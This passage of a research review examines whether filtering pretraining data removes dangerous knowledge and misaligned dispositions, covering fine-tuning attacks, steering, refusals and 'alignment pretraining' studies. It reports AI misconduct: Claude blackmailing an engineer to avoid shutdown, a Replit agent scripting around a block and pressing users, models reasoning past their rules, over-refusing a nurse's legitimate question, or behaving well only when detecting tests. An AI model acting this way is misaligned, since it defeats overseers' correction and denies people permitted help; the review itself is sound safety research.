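Roland and colleagues concluded, more hopefully, that larger models recover less of a deleted subject when an attacker fine-tunes them. But they fine-tuned every model on the same half a million tokens, while the original training sets grew with the models and the four dangerous subjects always made up 1% of the general text. If each subject had an equal share and the models read about 20 tokens per parameter, the smallest unfiltered model saw about 2.5 million tokens of virology and the largest about 250 million. The attacker therefore gave the smallest model a fifth of what its unfiltered counterpart had read and the largest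 only 0.2%, so it isn't surprising that the largest recovered less. The result still shows that a given small collection of papers closes less of the gap between filtered and unfiltered models when the models are larger, which is useful to defenders if the attacker can't get more papers.

RMU fell further behind filtering as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, the attacker's advantage against RMU was large enough that unlearning after training looks like a poor substitute for filtering, at least for anyone who plans to publish the weights.

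Larger models may also need cleaner filters. Shilov and colleagues point to research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a training set. The number of examples needed for an attack stayed roughly constant as models grew, even though the training sets were much larger. If accidental leaks behave the same way, a filter that lets through one harmful document in a thousand will become less adequate as training sets grow. Selective gradient masking worked better in larger models, where less of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the rest of the network. But those models ranged from 8 million to 64 million parameters, far too small a range to settle the matter.

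Rathi and Radford warn that the benefits of filtering could reverse in very large models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses or from a handful of search results. They would still filter, because a model without the knowledge has to reason about the subject at length before it can help, and a company's classifiers can monitor that reasoning. This protection works only while the company runs the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the classifiers and, as the combined attack showed, fine-tune it and give it the papers too.

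## Whether a model must know what harm is in order to avoid it

A model may need examples of bad behaviour to recognise it. Suppose developers delete every document that contains a certain ethnic slur from the training data. The model will almost never produce the slur unprompted. But if a user puts it in the first verse of a song and asks for a second, the model may repeat it because it has not learned that the word is offensive. A model trained on documents that used the slur in context could recognise it and decline.

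Filtering might therefore make a model less inclined to cause harm, but also less able to notice when someone is leading it to cause harm. Researchers have tested this mostly with toxic language, which is easy to find and measure.

### Adding 4chan to the training text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model on a lot of abusive text makes it easier to keep polite. They trained copies of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, on the same clean web text, about 20 billion tokens. To this they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous online forum known for abuse, varying the share from 0% to 25% in steps of 5%.

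As expected, the models generally became more toxic when trained on more 4chan data. Li and colleagues then tried to correct them by steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it writes. For each attention head, a component that carries information between words, they trained a simple classifier to tell toxic sentences from harmless ones using that head's activity. They picked the 30 of 384 heads whose classifiers did this best and pushed the activity of those heads away from toxicity.

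The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100. The two tests, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts, use different opening texts for the model to continue. Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

| Steering | Toxigen: clean | Toxigen: 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts: clean | Real Toxicity Prompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% 4chan |
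|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Weak steering gives the most convincing result. It made the 4chan model much less toxic than the clean one and barely harmed its predictions. But strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61, which means that the probability it typically gave to the correct next token fell by almost half.

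It is fairer to compare the models at similar losses, such as 2.85 for the 4chan model with medium steering and 2.88 for the clean model with strong steering. At these losses, the 4chan model was far less toxic on Toxigen but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts. The 4chan model therefore has a clear advantage when the correction is gentle, but whether it keeps that advantage under severe correction depends on the test.

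Toxicity after steering was lowest with 10% 4chan data, and rose again with more, though it stayed below the clean model's level. The pattern was similar with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of post-training that uses pairs of better and worse answers. After DPO, the clean model scored 38.9 on Toxigen, and the best score was 26.9, at 15% 4chan. The 4chan data helped ordinary fine-tuning on good answers very little, with scores between 37.5 and 39.3 at every mixture. Li and colleagues don't recommend 10% as a general rule, since the best proportion may differ for larger models and training sets.

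### Why a clearer concept is easier to control

The proposed explanation is about how a network stores concepts. To a rough approximation, each concept is a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular, and some have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over every other concept j,

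where each v is a direction of length 1. Entanglement is 0 if the concept is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. Pushing the network's activity a distance s along vᵢ also moves it s(vᵢ · vⱼ) along vⱼ. With an overlap of 0.8, a push of 10 units against toxicity would move some unrelated concept by 8.

The researchers tested this in a tiny network that had to store 12 features in 4 dimensions. Geometry requires at least one pair to overlap by 0.43 or more, and a typical feature's entanglement was around 0.8. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, but their entanglement fell sharply as the researchers added examples of them. The idea is that a model trained on clean text sees little toxicity, so its representation of toxicity overlaps with those of other concepts, and steering against toxicity damages those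 too.

The evidence from Olmo-1B fits this explanation but is less direct. Classifiers applied to the heads of the 25% 4chan model were, on average, only about one percentage point more accurate than those applied to the clean model. However, the 4chan model had more heads that separated toxic from harmless text especially well, and the steering used only the best heads.

The 4chan model is a good choice only for someone who controls how people use it. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave the steering off, which gives them a more toxic model than if the developers had filtered the data. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with nonsense strings that a program had optimised to make them comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the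 4chan model. The difference, 15 prompts out of 200, could be due to chance.

A clear internal concept of toxicity can also make a model behave worse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined a "toxic persona" feature that becomes more active when a model trains on bad advice. When the researchers turned this feature up in the original model, it got better at predicting every set of bad advice they tried and worse at predicting almost all the good advice. Strengthening the feature therefore helps a model fit bad advice during training. Nobody has tested whether a model trained on 4chan data is more likely to strengthen the feature in this way.

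Reducing what a model learns from toxic text can still work well if the method is precise enough. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates how much each token in the training data contributes to toxic output, and suppresses the effect of the worst ones during training. This reduced toxicity by up to a factor of ten compared with uncensored models, and up to a factor of three compared with methods such as DPO. So Li and colleagues have shown that toxic text can make some later corrections work better, but not that a model needs it to be polite.

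### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

Developers could also teach a model about harm without showing it the original text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5. They left pages that scored 0 unchanged and had a language model rewrite those that scored 1 to 3 to explain the sensitive material. For example, one page offered a picture of a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota, with almost no comment. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was and why it was wrong.

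The team rewrote the worst pages, which scored 4 or 5, as conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant declines and explains why. It then turned these conversations into articles, which it called moral education. It also put a warning marker into text it had flagged as harmful. When the finished model writes, a search procedure considers several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker.

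All the models had 1.7 billion parameters and later went through the same kind of safety training, after which almost none of them complied with harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety, and tested them again.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics |
|---|---|
| Everything, unfiltered | 38.8% |
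| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| With warning markers as well | About 8% |

Training the model on only the safest pages made it slightly worse than not filtering at all. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This is plausible, but the difference is only five percentage points. The filter also removed even mildly sensitive pages, so the result may not apply to a filter that removes only the worst ones.

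The larger improvements came from the text the researchers added. They say moral education helped most, but it lowered the success rate by only 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for refusals and 10.2 for rewritten pages. The refusals also gave the model extra practice at exactly what the test measured. Still, these models improved by reading text that explained harm, so a model may be able to learn what harm is without reading the abuse itself.

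When the researchers introduced the warning markers only during fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training, nearly four times as many as when they had used the markers from pretraining onward.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) notes that a model can comply with a request while still representing it internally as harmful. Producing harm also seems to rely partly on different mechanisms from refusing it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that models with alignment training refused more often after losing the weights most responsible for harmful answers, while models without it refused less. Developers may therefore be able to remove some of a model's ability to produce harm while keeping its ability to recognise it, at least in models that already have alignment training.

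### Facts and tendencies

The results on toxic text seem to conflict with those on biology, where filtering worked better than safeguards added after training. *Deep Ignorance* proposes that filtering works against precise knowledge but not propensities. A model needs particular facts to explain a laboratory technique, and those facts come from a small share of the training documents. It needs no special facts to insult someone or agree to a bad request, so deleting documents can't remove its ability to do either.

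A formula from Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, helps to explain why the two might differ. Let f be the kind of source the model takes itself to be continuing, such as an encyclopedia or a forum. The probability of the next token is then

p(next | context) = Σ p(next | context, f) × p(f | context),

summed over every kind of source. Whoever writes the context can change p(f | context). Suppose a model begins with odds of 1 to 999 that it is playing an assistant who helps with anything, and each example of such an assistant in the prompt is ten times likelier if that is true. After three examples the odds are about even, and after five the probability is 99%. (These numbers are invented.)

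Examples like these can bring out a tendency the model already has, but they can't supply missing facts. The model may infer from the context that a virologist is speaking, but if it never learned virology, it still can't predict what a virologist would say next.

*Deep Ignorance* tested the hypothesis on two of Maini and colleagues' models. With no attack, the model it calls "filtered" complied with no harmful requests, while the baseline sometimes did. The researchers then filled the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. On a scale where 1 means full and competent help, the filtered model scored 0.85 and the baseline 0.67. Fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful examples brought both to about 0.55. That is much less training than the 300 million tokens of biology that failed to bring filtered models up to the unfiltered model's level.

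This experiment provides limited support because it can't isolate the effect of filtering. The name of the model's file shows that its training text also included rewritten pages, refusals and warning markers, so the fairly small attack overcame a whole programme of safety pretraining. The models were also small, as *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges.

The hypothesis is more convincing for attacks than for ordinary use. Pretraining data affects how a model behaves by default, as *IF-GUIDE* found for toxicity. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which used text about AI itself, found that such effects survived further harmless fine-tuning. But a tendency that lasts through ordinary use may still disappear when someone tries to change it.

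Castillo and colleagues try to prevent whoever writes the context from controlling what kind of text the model produces. Their model, Mancelle-3B, receives a description of the intended text through a separate channel, which the rest of the model can read but not alter. It resisted hostile prompts that defeated ordinary ways of steering comparable models. This suggests that developers can make a tendency harder to change by building the control into pretraining, though the tests didn't include attackers who retrain the weights.

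Deception and manipulation don't fit neatly into either category. No realistic filter could keep a model from learning that it could lie about a failed test, but a filter could withhold the few documents that describe a particular monitoring system. Without them, the model might be unable to hide the failure even if it were willing to deceive.

Persuasion is a problem for the hypothesis. It takes a great deal of learning, but the material is everywhere, in advertisements, sermons, novels and courtroom speeches, so a developer couldn't filter it out without losing a large part of literature. Whether filtering works may depend less on whether something counts as knowledge than on whether it is confined to a small set of documents.

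Developers may not need to filter out persuasion if they can teach the skill without the unpleasant habits that sometimes go with it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes training a model on online replies that were both persuasive and toxic, using prompts that explicitly asked for a mean or harassing reply. The model then produced less harassment when the prompt no longer asked for it, presumably because it had learned to be nasty only when asked. An AI judge scored persuasiveness separately, but the researchers note that it may have rated replies as more persuasive simply because they were politer.

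### Refusing what is unfamiliar

If a model had to understand a subject to refuse questions about it, a model trained without medical data should be bad at refusing medical questions. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that the result depended on how the data was filtered. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions that people had typed into search engines and to answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new questions of both kinds.

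The model trained without medical tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary requests notably more often. The model trained with medical tokens masked instead of removed refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as health questions. The results were similar when the researchers trained the models to produce a single refusal token instead of a sentence.

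Rathi and Radford think the successful model learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That is enough to spot a medical question if medical words are the only ones it has never trained on. Toxicity is harder to detect this way, because most toxic sentences consist of ordinary words. A model trained on clean text has seen every word in "people like you should go back where you came from" but may not recognise that the sentence is toxic.

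The difference between removal and masking fits this account. Masking leaves medical words in the model's training input, so they are more familiar to it. Document filtering may also leave many of these words in documents mostly about other subjects, which would make familiarity a less reliable signal.

If the account is right, the filtered model can detect that a question belongs to the missing subject but represents little of what the question means. To check this, Rathi and Radford tested whether a simple classifier could use the models' internal activity to tell neurology from infectious disease. The classifier did poorly with filtered models, although it could separate medicine from everything else almost as well as with the unfiltered model.

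A model that refuses requests because the subject is unfamiliar has learned which requests it knows nothing about, not which ones are harmful. If a nurse asks how to clean a room after an anthrax case and a terrorist asks how to spread anthrax in one, the model will probably refuse both. Some developers would accept this, since the model couldn't have given the nurse a good answer anyway.

### If the missing knowledge arrives

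If a model's refusal depends on the subject being unfamiliar, the model could stop refusing once it learns the subject, which is also when it would become able to help. Such a refusal would be ignorance-dependent behaviour, in the sense used earlier, even though the developers had trained the model to refuse.

There is good evidence that unfamiliarity can cause refusals. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified internal features that respond to whether a model recognises a name. Turning up the feature for unknown names made the model refuse to answer a question about a famous basketball player. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) adjusted the familiarity signal in a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. When the signal was raised far enough, the model never refused questions about obscure or invented people, and when it was lowered far enough, the model refused every question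 about well-known people.

Those refusals mean "I don't know", while the refusals in Rathi and Radford's experiment were supposed to mean "I won't help". Training can mix the two up. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that teaching a model safety refusals first and admissions of ignorance second made it much worse at ordinary questions, perhaps because it had become reluctant to answer at all. Teaching them in the reverse order avoided this.

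A model that says it doesn't know an answer should stop saying so once it learns the answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) trains models to refuse when neither they nor the documents they have retrieved contain the answer, and to answer otherwise. That habit is sensible for a question about a train timetable, but it would be dangerous in a model that had just retrieved instructions for making a nerve agent.

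Nobody appears to have tested whether a filtered model trained to refuse still does so after it gains the missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford restored medical knowledge by fine-tuning in one experiment and trained models to refuse in another, but didn't combine the two. *Deep Ignorance* gave its filtered models the missing information in documents, but hadn't trained them to refuse. It also tested circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a subject, and showed that a safeguard can keep working when the answer is in the prompt. However, circuit breaking doesn't depend on the subject being unfamiliar to the model, so this result is little evidence about safeguards that do.

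The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could train a filtered model and an unfiltered one until both refused medical questions equally often, then paste a relevant medical article above each question. If the filtered model began to answer and the unfiltered one did not, the filtered model had probably been refusing because the subject was unfamiliar.

Researchers could then restore the knowledge more permanently by fine-tuning both the filtered and unfiltered models on medical papers. Maini and colleagues found that even school mathematics can weaken refusals, so another pair of models would have to train on the same amount of unrelated text as a control. The results would suggest that the new knowledge was responsible only if the filtered model trained on medical papers lost more of its refusals than the others did.

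Developers could also try to prevent the problem by including the missing information in some refusal-training prompts, so that the model learns to decline even when the prompt contains the answer. That would require showing the model some of the material they had filtered out.

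## What happens when text about misbehaving AI is removed or outweighed

A model can learn how to lie from almost any novel, so deleting stories about lying AIs won't prevent that. People who want to delete those stories hope to change how the model predicts an AI will behave. If that works, the model's better disposition might last even after it encounters the stories, but it might also disappear much earlier, during the ordinary training that comes next.

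### How a prophecy could fulfil itself

Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025) that training a powerful model to predict an essay about how powerful models will probably have bad goals makes the model more likely to adopt bad goals.

The proposed mechanism applies the earlier formula for kinds of source to kinds of character. When a prompt identifies the next speaker as an AI, the model's output depends on how much weight it gives to each kind of AI the speaker might be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives 30% of the weight to a treacherous AI that behaves badly 90% of the time, and 70% to a helpful AI that does so 5% of the time. It will then write bad behaviour about 30% of the time. If the weights change to 15% and 85%, this falls to about 18%.

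Developers could change what a model learns about how AIs behave by deleting stories about treacherous AIs or adding stories about helpful ones. But if they deleted nearly everything about AI, the model would learn little about what AI characters are like. It would have to draw on other characters in its training data, such as people, who don't always behave well either.

Turner said in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical". He also added a warning to his essay, saying that developers should change how they train AI and that pessimists should keep sharing their opinions. When a reader suggested fine-tuning a small model on gloomy documents, he replied that similar evidence already existed. He was more interested in whether the effect stayed strong when such text was only a small, scattered part of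 the pretraining data.

### Models that differed in what they read about AI

*Alignment Pretraining*, by Cameron Tice and colleagues, compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on unfiltered web data, and the second on the same data after a filter had removed most of the material about AI. The other two were trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced tempting choices. The AIs chose badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

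The filter deleted any document that named an AI company, an AI safety organisation or a fictional villain such as HAL 9000. It also deleted documents that contained both a word like "robot" and a word like "kills". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, much of it harmless, including a news report about a public meeting on the ethics of military AI.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions with two possible answers each. One question describes an AI designing its successor, which it can make either faithful to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety and from a textbook. The synthetic documents covered only the scenarios in the article questions, so the textbook questions tested whether the models applied what they had learned to other scenarios.

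Before post-training, the unfiltered model chose the bad action in 45% of the article questions. Filtering lowered this to 31%, and adding good examples lowered it to 9%. Adding bad examples raised it to 51%. On the textbook questions, the unfiltered model chose the bad action 40% of the time. Filtering lowered this to 22%, and adding good examples lowered it to 6%. Adding bad examples made no difference.

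All the models then went through the same post-training, which used about two million example conversations followed by DPO. The table shows how often each model made bad choices on the article questions. It includes some versions that were trained on the synthetic documents only during a final billion tokens of training.

| Text about AI | Before post-training | After post-training | After, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
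|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Bad examples added at the end | 74% | 46% | 43% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Good examples added at the end | 1% | 15% | 9% |
| Filtered, with good examples added throughout | 4% | 16% | 7% |

The good examples had a lasting effect, but the advantage of filtering shrank from 14 percentage points to between 4 and 6. Part of the original gap may have come from the test format. The researchers asked every question with the answers in both orders, so a model that always picks the first answer scores exactly 50%. The unfiltered model was the most likely to choose by position, which would have pulled its score towards 50%. The researchers also trained each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

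Telling the post-trained, unfiltered model "You are an AI assistant" raised its rate of bad choices from 35% to 41%. The same sentence raised the filtered model's rate by less than one percentage point. This fits the hypothesis that the unfiltered model had learned a worse idea of what AIs do. But the sentence made no difference to the model that had read bad examples throughout training, which should have been affected most.

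That model is also puzzling because it behaved better than the unfiltered one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training, as in the experiments with toxic text. The models that were trained on the bad examples only at the end got worse and stayed worse, so timing seems to matter, but nobody has explained why.

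### Removing bad examples and adding good ones

Adding good examples worked much better than filtering, and filtering added little once the good examples were included. After post-training, a model that used both methods scored slightly better than one that used good examples alone under one prompt, and slightly worse under another. Tice and colleagues concluded that the small benefit didn't justify the trouble of filtering in their setting.

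The researchers also offered a reason for the difference. Many of the good documents describe an AI that considers a bad action, sees why it would be tempting and decides against it. The filtered model had read almost nothing about AIs facing such choices, so they thought it was "likely ignorant of considerations related to harmful actions" that a deceptive AI might take. The filtered model resembles the innocent model in the earlier timer example, which had never read about anyone cheating on a measurement.

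The model with good examples is more relevant to whether good behaviour depends on ignorance. It had read all the science fiction and safety research that the filter removed from the other model's data and still behaved far better, so its good score can't have depended on never having seen that material. But a 9% failure rate is still high, and choosing between two written answers is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

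The content of the good examples mattered too. Tice and colleagues added rewritten classic novels, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but these had much less effect than documents about high-stakes choices. The successful documents closely resembled the test questions, and there were about 2,800 of them for each article question. They might have taught the model to recognise the good answer in a familiar kind of dilemma more than to be good. The textbook results count against the narrowest version of this explanation, but the textbook questions had the same format as the article questions and covered similar dangers.

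Ordinary models can also do well on this test. Olmo 2, an open model of about the same size, chose badly 17% of the time after its own post-training and 8% when told to be helpful, honest and harmless. These results are close to those of the model with good examples. Such documents may therefore help a developer who starts with a weak model and simple post-training more than one who already trains models well.

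Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering out detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because adding examples of well-behaved AI wouldn't remove that information.

### What later fine-tuning did

To test whether the effects would wear off, the researchers fine-tuned the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, none of it related to safety. The models generally kept the rates of bad behaviour they had after post-training.

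An earlier version of the experiment had suggested the opposite, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers used more data, and they withdrew the claim. In that version, after about 120 million tokens of similar material, the unfiltered model seemed to return to its worse behaviour from before post-training, while the filtered model and the model with good examples stayed good or improved. Had the result held, it would have been a strong argument for changing the pretraining data, because it suggested that post-training only superficially changes what a model learned earlier.

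None of the four main versions was consistently more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than the others. The researchers trained them all on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. Every version then began to give harmful or extreme answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, when the researchers asked a version that had earlier been trained on the good examples what it would do as ruler of the world, its answer called for absolute censorship.

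*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a result more favourable to removing bad examples. Researchers varied how much misaligned data a small model saw in pretraining, using an artificial world of simple tasks. On the harder task, misalignment from later training spread more widely when the model had seen more misaligned data in pretraining. It isn't clear that this would happen with real language, and the four versions in *Alignment Pretraining* showed no such pattern.

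### OpenAI's test on a stronger model

Tice's models were too weak to work as agents, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning (training by reward), which companies now use heavily. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes an attempt to address both limitations using a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025.

The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice's documents about well-behaved AIs, another on 230,000 documents about badly behaved AIs, and the third on neither. Each set had about 340 million tokens. All three versions then learned to reason through examples and reward on mathematics, coding and question-answering tasks. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide or exaggerate the effect of the documents.

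On Tice's own questions, the version with good documents did best and the version with bad documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than Tice had found, and all three models behaved much better than Tice's.

The differences were much less consistent in chat. The researchers ran seven tests, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations that tended to produce deception. The versions with good and bad documents scored about the same on five. The version with good documents did better on a test of whether a model would blackmail someone to avoid replacement, but worse on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing.

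Both versions did at least as well on every chat test as the one with no added documents. OpenAI suggests that training on text about AI alignment may have helped, however the stories ended. Alternatively, the documents may have made the models better at detecting tests, so that they behaved well only because they detected signs of one. The comparison also lacked a version trained on 340 million tokens of unrelated text, which would have shown whether the subject of the documents mattered.

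The three versions had about the same average score when tested as agents. The version with good documents did best on tests of collusion between AI agents and of falsified logs, but worst on a test of checking long documents. On many of the tests, the version with bad documents behaved better than the version with good ones. The researchers had no good explanation, but speculated that descriptions of failure might make failures easier for the model to recognise and for later training to correct.

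These results are discouraging for the hope that good stories would settle a model's character before reward training began. They are somewhat reassuring about bad stories, whose influence also faded. But OpenAI added documents without filtering any out, so every version had already been trained on whatever text about AI was in its pretraining data. A model never trained on text about treacherous AIs might have behaved differently. The researchers also acknowledge that more documents, different ones or earlier exposure might have had a larger effect.

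### The case that post-training matters more

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had already argued in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that what a model reads early in training matters little. The group had published a widely read scenario about a dangerous AI, and it was replying to some readers who said that publishing such scenarios might help bring them about.

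They pointed out that Claude 4 mostly acted like the assistant Anthropic had trained it to be, not like the Terminator. It seemed to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, which most people who write on the internet don't. Its faults, such as flattering users, looked more like behaviour that post-training had accidentally rewarded than habits copied from science fiction.

They expected training by reward to matter even more in future and to take up about half of the computation by 2026, though they admitted that they had no formal argument that a share of the computation gives the same share of influence over values. A model that learns to solve hard problems may come to care about success and treat rules as obstacles. They cited a coding agent at the company Replit that edited a file after users had told it not to. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate script to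 get round the block and then tried to persuade people to make the edit themselves.

In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Hu trained Claude on invented documents that described it as a habitual cheat, which made Claude more likely to cheat on a hard task. Further training that addressed its behaviour removed most of the effect. The documents were also far more prominent than a few stories scattered through pretraining would be.

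One reader replied that a model might fall back on characters from pretraining in situations that post-training didn't cover. The reader thought this might explain why chatbots encourage people's delusions, because flatterers in literature do the same. That example is weak, since post-training can reward flattery directly, but the general point has since gained better support. Another reader said the group's argument would fail if pretraining made a model clever enough to resist later training by avoiding the behaviour its trainers wanted to reward, but thought this very unlikely.

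Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer who was about to shut it down. They blamed its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and included little work as an agent with tools. They think the model treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do.

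Three findings support this explanation. In a related test, the model behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Stories about admirable AIs reduced its misconduct even though they weren't about blackmail. A larger set of documents, which combined such stories with material about the principles Claude should follow, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefit of documents about those principles lasted through later training that rewarded harmless behaviour.

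Sceptics, as in *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* (the word means a belief that makes itself true), answered that Anthropic had found training on thoughtful advice worked better than training on stories. The advice came in conversations where a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude explained what to do and why. Training on about three million tokens of these conversations cut misconduct on three tests, including blackmail, from 22% to about 1%. But advice could work best even if bad stories caused the misconduct, because it could have filled a gap in post-training that those stories had previously filled. Kutasov and colleagues added good stories without trying to remove bad ones, so their experiments don't show how much the bad stories contributed.

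*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) supports a position between the two sides. Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on different documents about how an AI should behave, then gave them identical fine-tuning, and the models ended up with different values. When later training fits more than one motive, the earlier documents can evidently determine which one the model learns. The AI Futures Project could still be right that later training overrides the earlier documents when the two conflict.

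### Further tests in the second half of 2026

Baines, Bostock and colleagues tested that disagreement directly in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), using models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. Its charter required it to pick crews by skill and by whose turn it was, regardless of cost. The largest model read 190 million tokens about AIs that followed the charter, then trained on 8,192 examples in which the crew that fit the charter also happened to be the cheapest. When the researchers later gave it cases where following the charter conflicted with minimizing cost, it followed the charter 90% of the time.

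They then repeated the fine-tuning but changed 164 of the examples so that the AI picked the cheapest crew in violation of the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Its answers in conversation still showed knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for it about as often as before. The disposition had mostly gone although the knowledge remained, and asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change.

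The charter also had less influence when the researchers replaced the examples with training by reward. In models that didn't write out their reasoning, the documents raised charter-following by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 when the models trained on examples. A version that did reason in writing sometimes quoted the charter and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

This was an invented game, and a company's own methods may work better than public ones. But Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found something similar in November with more realistic rules. They trained a 20-billion-parameter model to follow the rules, then rewarded it for breaking them. The earlier training slowed one of the two kinds of bad behaviour they tried, but prevented neither. On harmful requests, the model also became more likely than an ordinary one to argue that its rules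 didn't apply. It still referred to them in its reasoning, but had learned to get around them.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), a group that included several people from Tice's, tried to make use of bad examples. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, they trained a model on documents in which AIs misbehaved only in a special research mode with an invented name. They then fine-tuned it on dangerous advice, with a prompt that placed it in that mode. Outside the mode, the model behaved badly in 17% of cases on broader tests, compared with 41% for a model that had the same fine-tuning and prompts but hadn't been trained on the documents.

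The benefit appeared in a 120-billion-parameter model, but not reliably at 30 billion or 550 billion. Prompts that resembled the special mode could also bring the bad behaviour back. Inoculation prompting, the method described earlier of telling the model during fine-tuning to give harmful advice, worked at least as well overall. The experiment still shows that training a model on a lot of text about AI misconduct can make it less likely to copy that misconduct, if the text explains where the misconduct belongs.

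Two other projects removed undesirable examples from the data used after pretraining. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen and Bruce W., 2026) used an AI to predict which examples would make a model misaligned. Deleting those examples usually improved the model's answers to multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear. OpenAI's documents had also shown clearer effects on set questions than in conversation. Researchers who judge a filter only by multiple-choice tests may therefore overestimate how much it helps.

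*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes synthetic records of agents at work, written by a model instructed to include harmful actions. The researchers deleted those actions, but models trained on the remaining records still became misaligned. They suspect that traces remained in the choice of tools or the order of steps. A filter on stories about AI could have the same weakness if an author's idea of the AI as treacherous also affects passages where it does nothing wrong.

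Nobody seems to have repeated Tice's filtering experiment on a much larger model, or tested how a filtered model changes during reinforcement learning. The later studies mostly added documents, because pretraining a large model again without certain text takes far more compute than training an existing one on extra documents.

### Lasting through training and lasting through new knowledge

These experiments suggest that an early disposition can last through unrelated training and through training that rewards the same behaviour. It is much less likely to last if even a small amount of later training rewards the opposite behaviour, and reasoning training may weaken it even without doing so. The evidence is stronger for dispositions that developers added with examples of good behaviour than for those they produced by filtering.

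None of this directly tests whether good behaviour depends on ignorance. A filtered model could behave as well after millions of Python exercises as it did before, then change when it reads a persuasive argument that an AI should protect itself. Another model could stop behaving well during reward training without reading anything new about AI. To test this, researchers would need to put the missing stories and arguments in the filtered model's context and see whether its behaviour changed.

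The closest result comes from the models trained on bad examples only at the end of pretraining. Half a billion tokens of these documents raised the rate of bad choices from 45% to 74%, and post-training lowered it to 46%. Bad examples can therefore have a large effect even when they come late, but these models had already been trained on ordinary text about AI, and they received far more bad examples than any agent would find in a few web searches. A finished model might also be harder to influence because its behaviour is already established.

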